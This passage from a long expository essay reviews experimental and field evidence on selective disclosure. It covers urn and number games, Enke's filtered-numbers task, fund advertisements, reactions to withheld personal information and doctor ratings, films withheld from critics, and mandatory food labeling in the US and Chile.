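Fully skeptical evaluators would have gone from 100% to 0% in every row, and naive ones would not have changed. With human researchers, neither drop is statistically significant. Degan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about what the researcher would do, as well as naivety, may have contributed.

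Another reason to give less weight to the human results is that researchers departed from the strategy 16% of the time. This made a project with an open blue bin worth about 12 points on average, so evaluators who gave up 10 points for it came out slightly ahead on average. In the computer version, which is the cleaner test, evaluators reacted clearly but incompletely, and more strongly to the blue bin, where a mistake lost them 10 points, than to the red one, where it lost them about 3. With only 18 people, and with the blind rounds always first, the experiment provides little information about the exact size of the reaction.

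Selection sometimes helped these evaluators, as it can with the best three of ten balls. An evaluator who could keep 40 points by refusing the project should implement it unless both bins are blue. After a blind choice, she may see the blue bin of a mixed pair and wrongly refuse. A researcher who has looked first steers her toward the red bin. Evaluators who could keep 40 points earned an average of 57.3 points when the researcher had looked, compared with 54.2 after a blind choice. When they could keep 70 points, they earned slightly less if the researcher had looked. The published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023), likewise concludes that decision-makers don't allow enough for manipulation but may still benefit from it.

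Brown and Fragiadakis's *Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction* (2019) similarly compares evidence selected strategically with evidence selected at random. As Farina and colleagues point out, neither study varies how many facts the sender has or how many he can show, so neither can measure how skepticism changes with the size of the pool. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang's *Disclosure of verifiable information under competition* (2023) examines whether senders choose different evidence when they have rivals. In Sheth's number game, a rival made senders disclose more often. Senders with a large pool already fill their messages, so a rival could help receivers only by changing which facts senders pick.

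### When the audience doesn't know how much there was to choose from

Farina and colleagues told receivers N so that any remaining error would come from how the receivers reasoned about selection. Readers of an advertisement or a news story rarely know N, so they have to judge how many surveys the firm ran as well as what the published one means.

The arithmetic also becomes less intuitive. Suppose a receiver sees an A and thinks that the sender had either one ball or 50, with equal probability, and always shows his best ball. The correct answer is then 57%, not the 66% that comes from averaging the answers for one ball (82%) and 50 balls (50%). A sender with 50 balls can nearly always produce an A, while a sender with one ball often can't, so the A is itself a sign that the sender had many balls. Likewise, a favourable fact about a product should make the reader suspect both that the product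 is better and that the seller had more facts to choose from.

Farina and colleagues show that their model's main predictions still hold in a simplified version where only the sender knows N. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes a related theoretical result by Rappoport (2025), that receivers respond less favorably to a sender when they expect him to have more information. Neither result shows how well people estimate the size of the pool. An audience that rarely wonders how many surveys a firm ran would correct less than the students in New York did, while a cynical audience that assumes every firm ran fifty could correct too much.

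## Filtered signals, fund advertisements and unanswered questions

Someone who takes selected facts at face value may have misjudged the sender's motives or never thought about what the sender left out. The urn experiment can't separate these explanations, because receivers had to think about the sender's choices to interpret the balls he showed. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, replaced the sender with a computer that hid some of the evidence by a fixed rule everyone knew, and nobody stood to gain from other people's mistakes.

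### A filter without a motive

At the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side she had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Enke compares the rule to a social network that leaves out stories its users would disagree with. The final estimate could earn up to €18, falling to €13 if it was five points off and to nothing if it was ten points off.

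In one of the eight tasks, participants saw a 150, and those who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. The two numbers they didn't see must be below 100, because otherwise the computer would have shown them. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the correct estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6, or 110. The 74 participants who faced this filter guessed 119.4 on average, which is 53% of the way from 130 to 110. Across the eight tasks, the average guess made between 41% and 81% of the corresponding correction. Enke's own estimate, which limits the influence of extreme answers, is about half.

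Difficulty with the arithmetic did not explain the first group's guesses. Another 38 people did the same task with each hidden number replaced by 70 if it was below 100, or by 130 if it was above. The first group could have worked out the same information, but these people were given it, and they guessed 109.8 on average. When Enke later asked people in the filtered versions for the average of the numbers above 100, or of those below it, almost 80% got it right.

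Enke also looked for the rule that best fitted each person's answers. Of 224 people who faced the filter in three versions of the task, 150 were not even approximately correct, and 51 of these averaged only the numbers on the screen. The paper's title describes about a quarter of the participants well. Many of the others leaned in the same direction but answered too erratically to fit any rule. Among the half or so who were reasonably consistent, 87% either made the full correction or ignored the hidden numbers completely. This resembles the division into skeptical and naive receivers that Farina and colleagues proposed for the urn experiment, although Enke's task had no sender.

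Feedback didn't help. One group of 75 completed six extra tasks beforehand, two at a time, and learned the true averages after each pair, but they neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. Three rounds of feedback is far fewer than the 45 in the original number game. The true average was also an imprecise guide to how wrong a person's reasoning was, because it varied with the hidden numbers. In the example above, it would have been 117 with two hidden 90s and 103 with two hidden 50s, so a person who guessed 120 could easily have concluded she was nearly right.

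### Whether the hidden numbers come to mind

People might know that numbers are missing but not know how to allow for them, or they might not think of the missing numbers at all. Enke ran several further versions to find out which was true.

In one of them, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four chosen at random, so there was no selection to correct for. The hidden four should count as 100 each, so if the visible ones average 130, the best estimate is 115. Participants averaged only the visible numbers about as often as they had with the filter. So the mistake is broader than a failure to understand selection, and some of the error in the original task probably had nothing to do with the filter. In that task, a participant who saw 150, 110, 150 and 110 and counted the two missing numbers as 100 each would have answered 120. That answer is halfway from the naive estimate of 130 to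 the correct 110, and she could reach it without considering why the two numbers were missing.

Other versions made the arithmetic easier. The low numbers were now all 70, so anyone who had guessed "above 100" knew exactly what each hidden number was. The first group's high numbers were awkward to average, such as 104, 128 and 148. The second group's were all 130. The third group had the same high numbers as the first but only two draws to average instead of six. When the first group saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, the second saw four 130s and the third saw only the 150. Enke also repeated the original task with and without a printed hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer did not show.

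| Version | Share of the needed correction |
|---|---|
| Six draws, awkward numbers | about 60% |
| Six draws, only 70s and 130s | 87% |
| Two draws, awkward numbers | 78% |
| Original task, no hint | 50% |
| Original task, with hint | 70% |

Enke concludes that participants who are busy adding up awkward numbers have less attention left for the ones they can't see. That may be right, but the easier versions also made it more obvious that numbers were missing. A screen showing only 130s looks odd to someone who knows that half the numbers are 70s, and so does a single number when there should be two. Under either explanation, people did better because they were more likely to think of what was missing.

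The hint is the cleanest evidence, since it only repeated information from the instructions. The median participant went from making half of the correction to 90% of it. The average rose only to 70%, so some people must have ignored the hint, or remembered the hidden numbers and still not known how to adjust for them.

Seeing other people's answers seems less useful than a hint. In similar earlier experiments, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had the same information, and most kept their own. The pairs who chatted in Montero and Sheth's number game also changed their guesses very little.

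In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence from an investment game that people also neglect selection when they learn from other people's results. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if sophisticated investors are better at avoiding bad projects, because the results that others can observe then overstate the quality of the available projects even more.

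### Funds that happened to do well

A company with many mutual funds nearly always has one that has beaten the market lately. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009), Koehler and Mercer found that the median performance rank of the funds companies advertise was between the 79th and 100th percentile. If companies chose funds without regard to performance, the median would be around the 50th.

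A little selection is enough to produce such ranks. Suppose a company runs three funds of ordinary quality, whose results differ only by luck, and advertises whichever has done best. Half the time, the advertised fund will rank above the 79th percentile of the market. With ten funds, it will rank above the 93rd percentile half the time. An investor who concludes from the advertisement that the company is good at picking stocks is mistaken, because the high rank comes from luck and from having several funds to choose from.

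Koehler and Mercer then tested novice investors and financial professionals on a financial advertising task. Both groups treated the advertised returns as representative unless the advertisement made it clear that the company had selected them. Professionals presumably know that companies advertise their best-performing funds, so they seem to have failed to use that knowledge. In a further experiment, a simple cue about the full set of results from which the advertised ones came corrected this neglect for a large, well-known company. People's statistical reasoning ability also made a difference.

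Koehler and Mercer argue that people understand how companies choose what to advertise and what selected figures are worth, but generally ignore the sample space. Enke's hint supports this explanation. Their own evidence from transparent advertisements supports it a little less strongly, because an advertisement that admits to selection may tell some readers something new as well as remind others. We also shouldn't expect a reminder to remove the error everywhere, since receivers in the urn experiment knew the size of the sender's pool and still corrected too little.

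### People who would rather not say

If people make mistakes because they overlook missing information, they should become suspicious when an omission is impossible to overlook. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments in which people do seem to become suspicious. Participants judged others who had either disclosed embarrassing or discreditable things or ticked "Choose not to answer".

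Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information* describes the first experiment. Participants compared two potential dates who had filled in a questionnaire about five kinds of bad behavior, such as stealing, insurance fraud and not telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease. One had given the same answer, anything from "Never" to "Frequently", to all five questions. The other had given that answer to three and skipped two. Almost 80% of participants preferred the person who had answered everything, and most did so even when the answers were "Frequently". Akpan's (2016) *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release* describes one comparison among 126 people, in which 64% would rather date someone who admitted to not telling partners about such a disease than someone who skipped the question.

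The result for job applicants was more lopsided. John and colleagues asked 178 people to choose between two candidates. One said the lowest grade they had ever received was an F, and the other declined to give their lowest grade. The candidate with the F was chosen by 89% of participants.

Extreme skepticism can't explain this result. There is no grade below F, so an employer who assumed the worst about the silent candidate would consider both equally bad students and have no reason to prefer either. John told the Harvard Gazette (*Research gives edge to fessing up*, 2016) that she had at first expected people to be inferring the worst about the missing fact. But when participants estimated each candidate's worst exam score, their estimates were significantly higher for the silent candidate than for the one who admitted to the F. They preferred the candidate who admitted to the F because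 they considered that person more trustworthy.

These participants distrusted the sender without being especially skeptical about the fact, whereas Milgrom's buyer does the reverse. The exam scores they estimated don't support a reading of complete unraveling, in which people assume the worst, although Sah and Read (2020), in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, cite the work of John and colleagues as a case of it. Participants may even have been right to guess higher than an F, because people with a C or a D might also prefer not to say.

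People who prefer a candid person may be rewarding candor as well as penalizing hiding. In a version of the experiment about good deeds such as giving blood, some people's answers were missing because of a computer error. According to Discover Magazine, participants liked these people somewhat better than those who had chosen not to answer, but less than those whose answers were complete. So people do penalize the choice to hide, and they also find a profile with gaps less attractive even when nobody is to blame for them.

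Most of these choices were hypothetical, but John and colleagues also ran a version with real money. One player received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to give back. Players sent less to partners who had declined to answer personal questions, and so they got less back.

People don't seem to expect this reaction. When 103 participants imagined that they had smoked marijuana and were filling in a job application that asked about drugs, 70% chose not to answer. A similar number of participants in the role of employer preferred an applicant who said yes. By contrast, senders in the original number game predicted receivers' guesses almost exactly. John suggests that people learn to be guarded because they see others' shock when they admit something but rarely see the trust they lose by evading a question.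 The 70% may still have been right, because the employers were comparing an admission with a refusal, and a real applicant also competes with people who can truthfully say no. Cait Lamberton, a consumer researcher whom Akpan interviewed, warns that an employer may like an honest applicant better and still not want to hire one.

### An empty box and a refusal

John told the Harvard Gazette that the penalty depends on whether someone asked. An applicant who has used drugs but isn't asked about them can safely say nothing, at least in the short run, because the interviewer won't notice. The same might be true of a British graduate who leaves her degree class off her CV, since a CV has no empty box to show employers that it's missing. In theory, they should assume that she got a third, the lowest honors class, as researchers who studied such CVs explain in The Independent.

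This suggests a neat way to reconcile the evidence: a visible blank provokes suspicion, and an invisible omission does not. Sah and Read put it to a direct test. They had 1,104 people online imagine that they were looking for a doctor and read a profile of a "Dr. Green", with ratings from patients. The profile explained that all doctors in the region had ratings on five aspects of care. For trustworthiness, these ranged from 51 to 99. Some participants saw that Dr. Green had a 52, a 75 or a 99. For the rest, the trustworthiness rating was missing in one of four ways:

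- The whole row was absent, including the word "Trustworthiness".
- The row was there, with the range of other doctors' ratings and an empty box.
- The box contained the words "Doctor did not provide".
- The box contained the words "Doctor refused to provide".

Participants then rated how likely they were to choose the doctor, from 0 to 100. Their answers did not differ significantly between the empty box and the absent row. In both cases, they were about as willing to choose Dr. Green as when the profile showed a 75, the midpoint of the rating range. They were less willing when the doctor "did not provide" the rating, and less still when the doctor "refused". But even the doctor who "refused" received an average likelihood of 49, compared with 35 for a doctor who disclosed a 52.

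The response to the empty box was generous. If patients treat a silent doctor like one with a 75, every doctor with a lower rating does better by hiding it. If ratings are spread evenly between 51 and 99, the hidden ones would then average about 63, while all ratings together would average 75. Patients who responded as if the rating were 75 would therefore have made none of the needed correction for silence. Sah and Read's Dr. Green was fictional, so there is no true best response to compare with, but it is hard to think of one that would make 75 skeptical.

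However, when participants estimated the missing rating, their estimates fell as the omission became more conspicuous, so the empty box may have affected their beliefs a little without changing their choices. People who saw no row for the missing rating had also read that there were five ratings, so they could have noticed that one was missing, but a patient on a real website may not be told how many ratings there are.

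An earlier experiment by Sah and Read helps explain why an empty box has so little effect. They showed 493 people a doctor's profile with one of five ratings left out, and varied the explanation for the missing rating. The average ratings for doctors in the city were between 78 and 85 out of 100.

| Explanation for the missing rating | Average estimate of the rating | Doctor's overall quality (1 to 7) |
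|---|---|---|
| The researchers removed it at random | 77.0 | 5.10 |
| The doctor did not provide it | 75.9 | 5.11 |
| The doctor refused to provide it | 70.4 | 4.48 |

All these participants knew a rating was missing, because the researchers told them so and asked them to estimate it. Yet they largely ignored the reason it was missing, and drew nearly the same conclusion whether the doctor had left it out or the researchers had deleted it at random.

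Sah and Read treat "did not provide" and "refused to provide" as descriptions of the same deliberate act that differ only in salience. A reader could reasonably see another difference, since a doctor might fail to provide a rating through oversight, whereas a refusal implies that somebody asked. A refusal also sounds uncooperative, and some of the response may be the kind of distrust that John and colleagues found. The estimates fell most when the missing rating was for trustworthiness and did not fall significantly when it was for availability. Answers also varied much more after a refusal, which could mean that some people reacted strongly and others hardly at all.

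Prompting people to think about the missing rating did little by itself. In the Dr. Green experiment, half of those with a missing rating estimated it before saying whether they would choose the doctor, and the other half estimated it afterwards. The order made no significant difference (p = 0.07). Enke's hint worked better, probably because his participants had less left to work out once they remembered the hidden numbers. They knew from the rule that a missing number was low, whereas Sah and Read's participants had to infer this from the doctor's motives.

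The number game leads to the same conclusion. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' study could hardly have missed the blank on their screens, but without feedback they only partly corrected for it and guessed too high. Inattention therefore can't explain their error, though it may well explain most of the error when an advertisement looks complete.

In Sah and Read's experiments, people believed the hidden rating was the worst possible only when the refusal was highly conspicuous and they could compare several doctors side by side. Comparison alone is evidently not enough, since receivers in Sheth's game guessed no lower when a blank appeared next to a rival's number. A website could try to recreate these conditions by listing doctors together and printing "refused to provide" wherever a rating is missing. Judging by the response to Dr. Green's profile alone, the label would give a doctor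 rated 75 a reason to publish the rating, but a doctor rated 52 would still do better to refuse.

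## Films sold unseen and films withheld from critics

The doctor in Sah and Read's study was imaginary, and nobody lost money by misjudging him. Film sellers have withheld information about real products from cinemas and moviegoers, who do lose money when they misjudge a film. American distributors used to ask cinemas to bid for the right to show films they had not yet seen, a practice called blind bidding. A laboratory version of this market came close to complete unraveling. Moviegoers seem to have been less skeptical, though the evidence on them is harder to interpret.

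### Blind bidding in the laboratory

Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, ran laboratory markets in which each seller knew more about the quality of an item than the potential buyers did. The seller could reveal the quality or make the buyers bid blind.

Buyers did not assume the worst at first, but the market gradually unraveled toward that point, as the theory describes. Forsythe and colleagues conclude that a model in which buyers "assume the worst" predicts behavior well. By the end, the items tended to go to the buyers who valued them most. Unlike Grossman's buyer, who relies on reasoning alone, these buyers needed experience, as did the receivers who got feedback in the original number game.

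In an auction, one or two naive bidders can keep the price up however skeptical the others are, because the highest bidder gets the item. But the naive bidders are also the ones who overpay, so they get the clearest evidence that they should be more skeptical.

A later analysis of the same data suggests that the bidders were much more naive. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, by the economists Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, reports that Eyster and Rabin estimated χ at 0.8 for this experiment, which would mean that bidders made only 20% of the needed correction. The two results may differ because Forsythe and colleagues' conclusion is mainly about where the market ended up, while a single χ fitted to a whole session would average early bids with later ones.

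### Sellers who may not know

A distributor who offers a film before it is finished may not know how good it will be. Jung and Kwon (1988) showed in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* that disclosure is only partial when investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. King and Wallin (1991) studied the same problem in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*.

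The effect on the correct estimate is surprisingly large. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a proportion p of sellers know theirs. In equilibrium:

**correct estimate after silence = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))**

If every seller is informed, the answer is 0. If one in five is uninformed, the answer is 31, and informed sellers hide anything worse than that. Even if only one in a hundred is uninformed, the answer is 9. A few uninformed sellers therefore make it possible for many informed ones to hide what they know.

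Jung and Kwon also point out that such a manager can give himself away. If investors hear bad news from another source and he then reveals that things are not quite as bad as they feared, he must have known all along.

Studios that withhold a finished film from critics usually have some idea of how good it is, because they nearly always show it to test audiences first. Cost is also unlikely to be the reason. The films that Brown and colleagues studied for their draft had a median production budget of $35 million, while screenings for critics cost thousands of dollars.

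### Films that opened without reviews

Studios normally show a new film to critics early enough for reviews to appear by opening day. When they don't, the industry calls it a cold opening, and reviews usually appear after the first weekend. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo asked whether moviegoers understood what a cold opening implied, in the published version of *To Review or Not to Review* (2012) and again in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013).

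Of the 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009, studios withheld 163, or 11.5%, from critics. Critics later gave the withheld films an average score of 30 out of 100, compared with 47 for all 1,414, and none scored above 67, according to the published figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012).

If moviegoers had correctly inferred the quality of films withheld from critics, those films should have earned about as much as equally bad films that critics had seen. Brown and colleagues compared revenues for the 1,303 films with the necessary data, controlling for critics' and fans' ratings, the number of cinemas, the production budget, advertising, competing releases, the fame of the leading actors, genre, age rating and release date. The table shows how much more the withheld films earned, with the estimates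 converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Extra revenue of withheld films | 2000–2009 | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening weekend | 23% | 6% (could be chance) | 35% |
| Total US box office | 34% | 13% (could be chance) | 47% |

A withheld film earned about $25 million on average, so the opening-weekend estimates for the two periods suggest a gain of between $1.5 million and $8.75 million. Cinemas can't have caused this gain by giving the films more screens, because studios settle those contracts long before deciding whether to show a film to critics.

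Brown and colleagues also compared withheld films with reviewed films that had seemed about as likely to be withheld. This raised the estimated premium to between 43% and 70%. They report 35% to 55% because they read the logarithms directly as percentages. For 2000–2005 alone, however, the matched comparison showed no premium. Nearly all the evidence for a premium therefore comes from 93 films released in four years.

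### Markets where reviews had already appeared

If withholding a film from critics works by keeping audiences uninformed, it should stop working once the reviews are out. The draft covered 856 films up to mid-2006 and found a premium of about 15% for withheld films in American cinemas. It found no advantage in British cinemas, Mexican cinemas or American video rentals, where most of the releases came later, and the estimates there were slightly negative.

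This support is weaker than it seems. The estimate for rentals had a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a premium of 15% could have existed there too. In the 2013 paper, which uses more films, Brown and colleagues call the premium abroad "less pronounced", most clearly in Mexico, and no longer absent.

The American figures also don't fit the explanation well. Critics' reviews of a withheld film are available by the Monday after it opens, yet the premium is larger for the whole run than for the first weekend. Brown and colleagues suggest in the draft that people take a strong opening as a sign of quality, so early mistakes carry over into later weeks. In the draft's data, a withheld film did no better after its first weekend than a reviewed film with the same opening. That is consistent with their suggestion, but also with withheld films having more popular appeal than their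 ratings imply.

Fans' ratings are better evidence that someone was misled. On the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where viewers score films out of 10, withheld films scored about half a point lower than reviewed films of comparable quality. Brown and colleagues attribute this to naive moviegoers who would have stayed away if they had read reviews, but who instead saw the withheld film, disliked it and rated it accordingly. They compare these moviegoers to diners who keep choosing restaurants that leave prices off their online menus and complain about the bill each time.

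### Other explanations for the extra revenue

Withheld films earn more than their ratings predict, and this premium does not seem to come from critics punishing studios for shutting them out. If critics rated these films too harshly, the films would earn a premium without fooling anyone, but fans would also like them better than the critics' scores suggest. Fans actually like them less. The premium is also about the same size whether Brown and colleagues measure quality by critics' or fans' ratings.

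Marketing is a more plausible cause, since a good trailer can sell a bad film. Brown and colleagues argue that a studio with such a trailer would pay to show it widely, so heavily advertised withheld films should do especially well, but they did worse. Studios also spent about $10 million less on advertising a withheld film than a reviewed one, and an executive at Fox told the researchers that distributors tend to tighten spending once they decide to withhold. A large hidden marketing push is therefore unlikely, but a title or premise could still draw audiences with little advertising, and studios might withhold exactly those films.

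Many withheld films belong to genres whose fans may not care what critics think. Comedies and horror or suspense films made up 80% of the withheld films in the draft but only 54% of all films. If their audiences ignore critics, a bad comedy will earn more than its rating predicts whether or not critics see it early. But the relationship between critics' and fans' ratings was about equally strong in every genre, and withheld films had a premium in every genre except animation, where the estimate depended on one film, *Doogal*. Studios would also have no reason to withhold a film from critics if its audience ignored reviews.

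Brown and colleagues think the most promising alternative explanation is that moviegoers don't know which films were withheld. They reply that people who miss reviews miss them for good films too, so good films should pleasantly surprise them, and bad films should disappoint them equally whether or not critics saw the films early. The ratings show neither pattern.

That argument works against people who never come across reviews, but not against someone who would hear about a bad review if there were one and doesn't notice when there is none. Reviews keep her away from bad films that critics have seen, but not from withheld ones. She overestimates, and is disappointed by, the same films as a naive moviegoer, so the two can't be told apart by box-office figures, just as the diners in the earlier restaurant example couldn't be told apart by sales figures. In the 2013 paper, Brown and colleagues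 acknowledge that surveys would probably find many moviegoers unaware of cold openings.

### Estimating how far moviegoers and studios think ahead

The 2013 paper also estimates how many steps of the unraveling each side works through. It uses the cognitive hierarchy model, which is related to level-k reasoning. In the cognitive hierarchy model, people at each level expect everyone else to be spread across the levels below.

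Brown and colleagues rank films by critics' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, with the average film at 50. A moviegoer who takes no steps of reasoning expects a withheld film to be average. One who takes one step realizes that studios would then withhold every film below 50, so she expects a withheld film to be at 25. One who takes two steps expects the audience to be a mixture of the first two kinds. If moviegoers take 1.6 steps on average, she concludes that studios will withhold films below about 34, so she expects 17. Moviegoers who take the most steps expect about 13 rather than 0, because they know that others are less skeptical.

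The average number of steps determines what proportion of people are at each level. For moviegoers, Brown and colleagues infer this average mainly from revenue. The more a withheld film earned for its quality, the better the audience must have expected it to be, and the fewer steps they must have taken. For studios, they infer it from which films were held back, since a studio that thinks its audience is skeptical will withhold very few films.

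| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Moviegoers' average steps | 1.6 | 0 |
| Studios' average steps | 100 (the maximum allowed) | 5 |
| Quality moviegoers expected | 25 | 50 |
| Actual average of withheld films | 13 | 24 |
| Share of the needed correction | 68% | 0% |
| Premium in the data | 6% | 35% |
| Premium predicted by this model | 11% | 19% |
| Premium predicted with full skepticism | −10% | −7% |

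The last row is negative because fully skeptical moviegoers would expect every withheld film to be the worst possible, and most were better than that. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts the right direction, but its overall fit in the first period is only slightly better than the fully skeptical model's. The difference is clearer in the second period.

Brown and colleagues note that their estimate of 1.6 steps is within the range experimenters usually find, 1 to 2.5. But its standard error is 9.9 steps, so moviegoers could have been anything from completely naive to almost fully skeptical. The 68% in the table is close to the results of the number game, but it is equally uncertain. In the draft, Brown and colleagues also fitted Eyster and Rabin's cursed model to many of the same films and got a χ of 0.92, which means that moviegoers made 8% of the needed correction. All these figures assume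 that the whole premium comes from mistaken beliefs about quality. The film data give some reason to think that audiences overestimated these films, but they can't show by how much.

### Why studios did not withhold more films

On these estimates, studios withheld far fewer films than would have been profitable. If moviegoers expected a withheld film to be at 25, it would have been profitable to withhold roughly the bottom quarter of films in the first period, but studios withheld 6%. In the second period, when moviegoers expected a withheld film to be at 50, it would have been profitable to withhold about half, but studios withheld 18%.

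Brown and colleagues think that studios overestimated how much moviegoers would infer from missing reviews, and gradually corrected the mistake. Studios withheld between 5% and 8% of films from critics in most years up to 2005, then 19% in 2006 and 23% in 2007. Executives talked as if a missing review did less harm than a bad one. Greg Basser, who ran Village Roadshow Entertainment Group, told the researchers that if a studio screens a bad film for critics, "all they can do is say something" that may keep people away.

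Studios may also have misjudged their own films. In the draft, Brown and colleagues tested a model in which moviegoers are fully rational but studios overrate their films. In the best fit, each studio overestimated its film's quality by 28% of the gap between its true quality and a perfect score. This model explained studios' decisions much better than one without such optimism, so the rarity of withholding is not by itself evidence that studios expected audiences to see through it.

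Studios withheld 18% of films in the later period, and those films averaged 24 on the quality scale. The worst 18% would have averaged about 9, so studios must have shown critics many terrible films while hiding some mediocre ones. Perhaps they judged quality badly, or considered things that the model leaves out, such as a film's particular appeal or their own reputation. If they withheld the films that stood to gain most from it, the estimated premium overstates what they would have earned by withholding the rest. Brown and colleagues warn that a critically acclaimed film would probably not make more money without reviews.

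Moviegoers seem to have become less skeptical as withholding became more common, the opposite of what happened among the bidders in the laboratory. Brown and colleagues favor turnover as the explanation, though they say they cannot prove it. About a third of tickets go to people aged 12 to 24, so inexperienced customers keep replacing those who have learned. Moviegoers also have few chances to learn, since each may see only a handful of withheld films in a lifetime and can blame each disappointment on bad luck, while studios see the box-office figures for every withheld film.

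### Reviews since 2009

Brown and colleagues' data end in 2009, so they can't show whether the premium persists now that people routinely check films' scores on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews. The draft noted that websites and blogs were already leaking information about films before release. More leaks should make withholding less profitable, yet the premium was largest in the last four years of the data.

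Later research on early reviews has mostly examined whether they can be trusted. UC Davis' *Because You Love the Movie, I Know It Will Fail* describes a study that found critics whose enthusiasm before release predicted a poor opening and whose dislike predicted a good one. *Baywatch* and *Tomb Raider* both had positive early reviews and dismal openings. Maryland Today's *Why Critics Don’t Pan Blockbusters … At Least Not Right Away* reports research suggesting that publications are strategic about their first reviews of heavily promoted films and video games. Neither tests whether audiences infer that a film is bad when reviews are missing, but both bear on Brown and colleagues' assumption that critics reveal a film's quality once they have seen it. If early reviews are sometimes too favorable, a studio has less reason to withhold a bad film from critics.

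A review website could also make it easier to notice that a film was withheld from critics, because the film would have no score on the day it opens. That would help moviegoers who wouldn't otherwise have realized it. It might do little for those who already knew, because Sah and Read's participants were as willing to choose a doctor whose rating box was empty as one with an average rating.

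## Nutrition labels and energy ratings before and after they became compulsory

Studios chose which films to withhold from critics, so the withheld films may have differed from the reviewed ones in ways that researchers couldn't measure. When a law makes disclosure compulsory, researchers can make a closer comparison, because they can follow the same product before and after the information appears. A change in sales or prices suggests that buyers had not worked out the information for themselves, though it is harder to tell how skeptical they had been.

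### What a new label can reveal about old beliefs

Suppose five salad dressings have 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving and sell equally well. The makers of the two leanest print the fat content on the bottle, and the other three print nothing. A naive shopper thinks each unlabeled dressing has 10 grams, the average of all five. A shopper who makes the best response expects 14 grams, the average of the three unlabeled ones, and a shopper who assumes the worst expects 18. A new law then requires every maker to print the fat content. The table shows the change in each shopper's estimate, in grams.

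| Unlabeled dressing | Naive shopper | Best response | Assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 grams | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 14 grams | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| 18 grams | +8 | +4 | 0 |
| Average of the three | +4 | 0 | −4 |

The usual prediction, that compulsory labels can't hurt the worst product if shoppers already assume the worst, holds when unraveling is complete. Only the fattiest dressing is then unlabeled, and shoppers learn nothing from its label. But when leaner dressings are unlabeled too, the fattiest can lose customers to them once all are labeled, even if nobody thinks worse of it than before. In every column, the estimate for the fattiest dressing rises by 8 grams relative to the estimate for the leanest unlabeled one. Comparing the unlabeled dressings with each other therefore shows whether shoppers could tell them apart, but not how skeptical they were.

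The bottom row is more useful for that. If shoppers were naive, the unlabeled dressings as a group should lose sales to those that already had labels when the law takes effect. If shoppers made the best response, the group's sales should stay about the same, and if they assumed the worst, its sales should rise. These predictions assume that shoppers care about fat and that nothing else changes at the same time.

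### Salad dressings

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods. The study combined information from the labels with scanner data, which are supermarkets' records of checkout sales.

Before the Act, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label and most of the fattier ones did not. Labels were cheap and credible, so cost does not explain the missing ones well. Unraveling had begun, as the theory predicts, but it stopped early. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat, even though the makers of the leaner ones could have used labels to set them apart from the fattiest. When labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

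These results show that unraveling was only partial and that shoppers had not fully inferred how much fat was in each dressing. The decline rules out the strongest form of the theory, in which shoppers would have learned nothing new from the law. But the results don't show that shoppers had underestimated the fat in unlabeled dressings, because the fattiest dressing in the example above could lose sales whatever they had assumed.

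Like the box-office figures, the fall in sales can't show whether shoppers misjudged what a missing label meant or never looked for one. The new labels may also have made fat more prominent, so that people who already had a fair idea of how much they were eating began to care more about it.

Other changes in those years could have had the same effect. The Act also set rules for the health claims that makers could print, and shoppers may have been growing more worried about fat anyway. A minority of the fattier dressings already had labels before the Act, which allows a partial check. If shoppers were turning against fat in general, sales of these dressings should have fallen too, whereas news about fat content gave shoppers no reason to abandon a dressing whose label they could already read.

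### Warnings on Chilean cereals

To tell whether a label gives shoppers new information or only makes known information more noticeable, researchers need to know what shoppers believed before the label appeared. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, collected this information for breakfast cereals in Chile. Since June 2016, Chilean law has required a warning on the front of packaged foods that exceed a limit for calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits included 350 calories and 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams.

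In Chile, unlike in the American case, packages already carried nutrition tables, so the makers were not strictly concealing anything, and shoppers could learn from a warning only what they could have found by turning the box over. The Chilean evidence is therefore about whether shoppers understood what they were buying, and only indirectly about how they interpret non-disclosure.

Barahona and colleagues used purchase records from Walmart, the country's largest food retailer, for May 2015 to March 2018. They compared 41 cereals that got a warning with 27 that did not, adjusting for price changes. Sales of the cereals with warnings fell by 26.4% relative to the others, with no sign of recovery.

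They also surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina to find out what shoppers believe about these cereals without warnings. They then split the 41 cereals by how many calories people thought they contained. Sales of the 20 thought lowest in calories fell by about 40% and stayed down. Sales of the 21 thought highest also dropped at first, but the effect faded within about six months.

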